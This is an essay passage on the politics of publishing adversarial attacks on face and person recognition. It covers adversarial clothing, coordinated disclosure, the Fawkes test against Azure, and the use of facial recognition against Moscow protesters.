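*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) defends people who attack surveillance systems. A face recogniser can't tell whether a masked person is a protester or a bank robber, so software that defeats masks works against both. Whether that is desirable depends on who runs the software and whom they are looking for. DARPA announced in 2019 that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived", without specifying who might be deceiving it.

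Hardening can also block attacks used for purposes other than hiding from a camera. A photographer can alter pictures of a protest before posting them so that software is less likely to identify the people in them. An outsider can probe a credit-scoring model to find out whether it relies on race, but this is harder if the model resists all such attacks.

By the same reasoning, publishing an attack could also help stalkers, since a garment that hides a dissident would also hide a stalker. But a stalker can already wear a mask or a hood, and current garments are so conspicuous that they would be a poor choice for following somebody.

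*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* also warns of escalation. In its example, protesters wear masks, and the state improves its software until it recognises covered faces. The protesters switch to adversarial clothing, and the state hardens its system with a publicly available toolkit. When the protesters try adversarial glasses, the state turns to gait or iris recognition instead. A successful garment could therefore lead to more invasive surveillance of the people who wear it.

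But vendors have other reasons to develop such methods. Veritone already sells a product that tracks people without using their faces, and nothing in the accounts of its origin suggests that adversarial clothing prompted it. Publishing garment designs probably adds little to this kind of escalation.

Albert and colleagues therefore ask more restraint of vendors than of researchers. They want vendors to refuse to sell to governments with poor human rights records, and to refuse to help clients harden systems against protesters where rights are at risk. They also suggest that vendors build in features that record how clients use a system, or that disable it when it detects misuse. They concede that similar voluntary measures have had limited success in restraining spyware makers.

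Publication also lets outsiders check claims, even if vendors don't cooperate. Because Thys and colleagues had described their method, Xu and colleagues could show how poorly their patch worked on a shirt. A city buying cameras could ask bidders to repeat a published test. A defence lawyer could use one to challenge a claim that the software found nobody else at a crime scene. None of the work discussed here records a court or public purchaser using a garment study this way, so these last two uses are only possibilities for now.

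### Why this differs from reporting a software flaw

Computer security has an established way to publish attacks, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor privately, gives it time to release a fix (often 90 days), and then publishes the details. This works reasonably well because the vendor and the program's users both want the flaw fixed.

With surveillance cameras, the people on screen are not the vendor's customers, and some of them benefit from the flaw.

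| | Flaw in a web browser | Weakness in a police camera's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed by the flaw? | People who use the browser | Nobody on camera, though the operator may miss people |
| Who benefits from a fix? | People who use the browser | The vendor and the operator |
| Who loses from a fix? | Criminals and spies who exploit the flaw | Anyone who relies on the pattern, including dissidents |
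| How complete is a fix? | It usually removes that flaw | A redesigned pattern may still work |

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern that defeats a police camera and gives the vendor 90 days' notice before publishing. If the vendor retrains the detector and every camera receives the update by day 90, the pattern is useless by the time protesters can read about it. If the researcher publishes at once, protesters have up to 90 days to use it. Delaying publication of a browser flaw protects the browser's users, but here the delay would protect the camera's operator.

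The usual procedure makes more sense for self-driving cars, because a pedestrian wants the car to detect them. But developers can build on the same public detectors for both cars and cameras, so a method that makes a car safer may also make a camera harder to evade. A researcher can't limit a published defence to one of these uses.

A researcher could instead tell a digital rights group or a regulator first. A rights group could warn people about garments that fail, and a regulator could ask whether the police had tested the product before buying it. Neither can repair the detector, but in this case the researcher may not want it repaired.

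### Has either side benefited so far?

None of the sources discussed here documents a case of an adversarial garment protecting a dissident. This is only weak evidence that the garments don't work, because wearers would rarely know if one had protected them, and those who believed it had would have good reason to keep quiet.

There is no documented case of a vendor fixing its product against a published garment either. Outsiders could detect a fix more easily than a successful evasion if they could test the product before and after an update. They can do this with some online services, but not with most police cameras.

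The closest case is the failure of Fawkes against Microsoft's Azure service. Janssen and Carton (2021), in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, trained Azure on 70 altered photographs of one of them and pictures of 40 other people, then tested it on 31 ordinary photographs of the same person. Azure identified all 31, even when the training photographs had the strongest alteration, although its average confidence fell from 96.6% to 79.3%.

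The test used one face and only the latest version of Azure, so it can't show why the protection failed. Even if Microsoft deliberately responded to Fawkes, that program had far more users than any adversarial garment is known to have had.

On this evidence, a working attack could be more useful to a vendor than to a dissident, because the vendor can rerun it on its own detector, while the dissident has to guess which detector is running. But the vendor benefits only if it retrains the detector, and it has little reason to while so few people wear the clothes.

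### What researchers could hold back

Some designers try to help evaders without helping vendors by publishing a method but keeping the finished patterns secret. This withholds little from a competent vendor, which can run the method itself or use adversarial training without the finished garment. The secrecy hinders independent testers more, because they need the actual pattern to check whether it works. It also can't last long once people wear the pattern in public, because the operator's cameras record it.

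Another option is to generate a new pattern for each user, as noRecognition does. The aim is for a vendor that learns to resist one person's pattern to still fail on everyone else's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues discuss the same idea for altered photographs, which would need secret randomness for each user so that training against one user's alterations doesn't help against another's. They found that existing tools don't achieve this, and they call designing one that does an open problem.

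A vendor that can order adversarial clothing patterns from a shop, or run the program that makes them, can collect a thousand examples and train its detector on them. Patterns that look different to a person may exploit the same weakness in the detector. If so, the training would also work against new patterns.

Researchers could also share a garment privately with the people most likely to need it and test it with them before publishing. The 2020 audit of physical tests recommended including members of heavily policed groups. The tests could use the same kind of cameras that a local police force has bought, and participants could say which risks matter to them. A protester who mainly fears a visit from the police a week later needs something different from someone who wants to get past a shop's alarm. The tests don't have to use a real police camera, which would expose participants to the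 risk they are trying to avoid.

Publishing failures is probably the most useful option. A report that a shirt doesn't work on a certain camera gives the vendor nothing to repair, but it may stop someone from relying on the shirt. Janssen and Carton's test gave Fawkes users this kind of warning, using a few hundred photographs and a public service. Bagley and colleagues left their poor physical results on unseen detectors out of their paper, though these would have been especially useful to an evader.

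### The cost of false confidence

Protesters whose adversarial clothing fails might be identified and visited by police later. Amnesty International's *Russia* (2021) reports that Moscow police used facial recognition to identify protesters after a rally in support of the opposition leader Aleksei Navalny, and visited dozens of peaceful activists at home in April 2021. Natalia Zviagina, the director of Amnesty's Moscow office, said that the main risk had previously been a beating or arrest at the rally, but that people who avoided this could no longer feel safe.

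None of these activists is reported to have worn an adversarial garment. If one of them had relied on a shirt designed to defeat a person detector and left their face uncovered, they might not have discovered the mistake until the police came to their door.

Schneier, who co-wrote *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, warned in 2026 that people will wrongly trust these clothes. The warning is consistent with that paper, because a person can have good reasons to evade a camera and still have no garment that works. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* requires that attacks published for a good cause introduce no new kinds of harm. By that standard, a paper or shop that promises protection should at least name the detector it tested and state whether the wearer's face can still be recognized.

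### Clothing as protest

An adversarial garment can also serve as a protest without fooling any software. Moscow's network of face recognition cameras grew from 1,500 in 2017 to more than 100,000 by early 2020, according to The Moscow Times (2020). That February, a group of artists and activists called Follow painted coloured shapes on their faces and went out to demonstrate against the cameras.

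Police detained the demonstrators in less than 20 minutes, while they were still applying the paint outside the presidential administration, RFE/RL (2020) reports. The group then cancelled a lecture on how to apply it, out of concern for attendees' safety. The officers could see the demonstrators directly, so it made no difference whether the paint could confuse a camera.

The protest attracted international press coverage, but the authorities still used face recognition against demonstrators the following year. No evidence discussed here links an adversarial garment to a change in surveillance law. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think legislation is the only real hope for people who want to avoid face recognition. According to NDTV, Wenger told MIT Technology Review that regulation would help but would always leave a gap between what the law allows and what people want. She sees tools like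 Fawkes as a way to fill that gap.

A garment can help a campaign for legislation by making people notice the cameras and ask who runs them. A loud pattern is useful for this, though it is a drawback for someone trying to hide. Weckert and Didero both describe their designs partly in these terms. But headlines that promise invisibility attract more attention than accurate ones, so a designer who wants publicity may be tempted to leave them uncorrected. A designer whose only aim is to start an argument about cameras can safely publish the pattern, the code and every failed test, because a vendor's update wouldn't make the shirt less noticeable to people.
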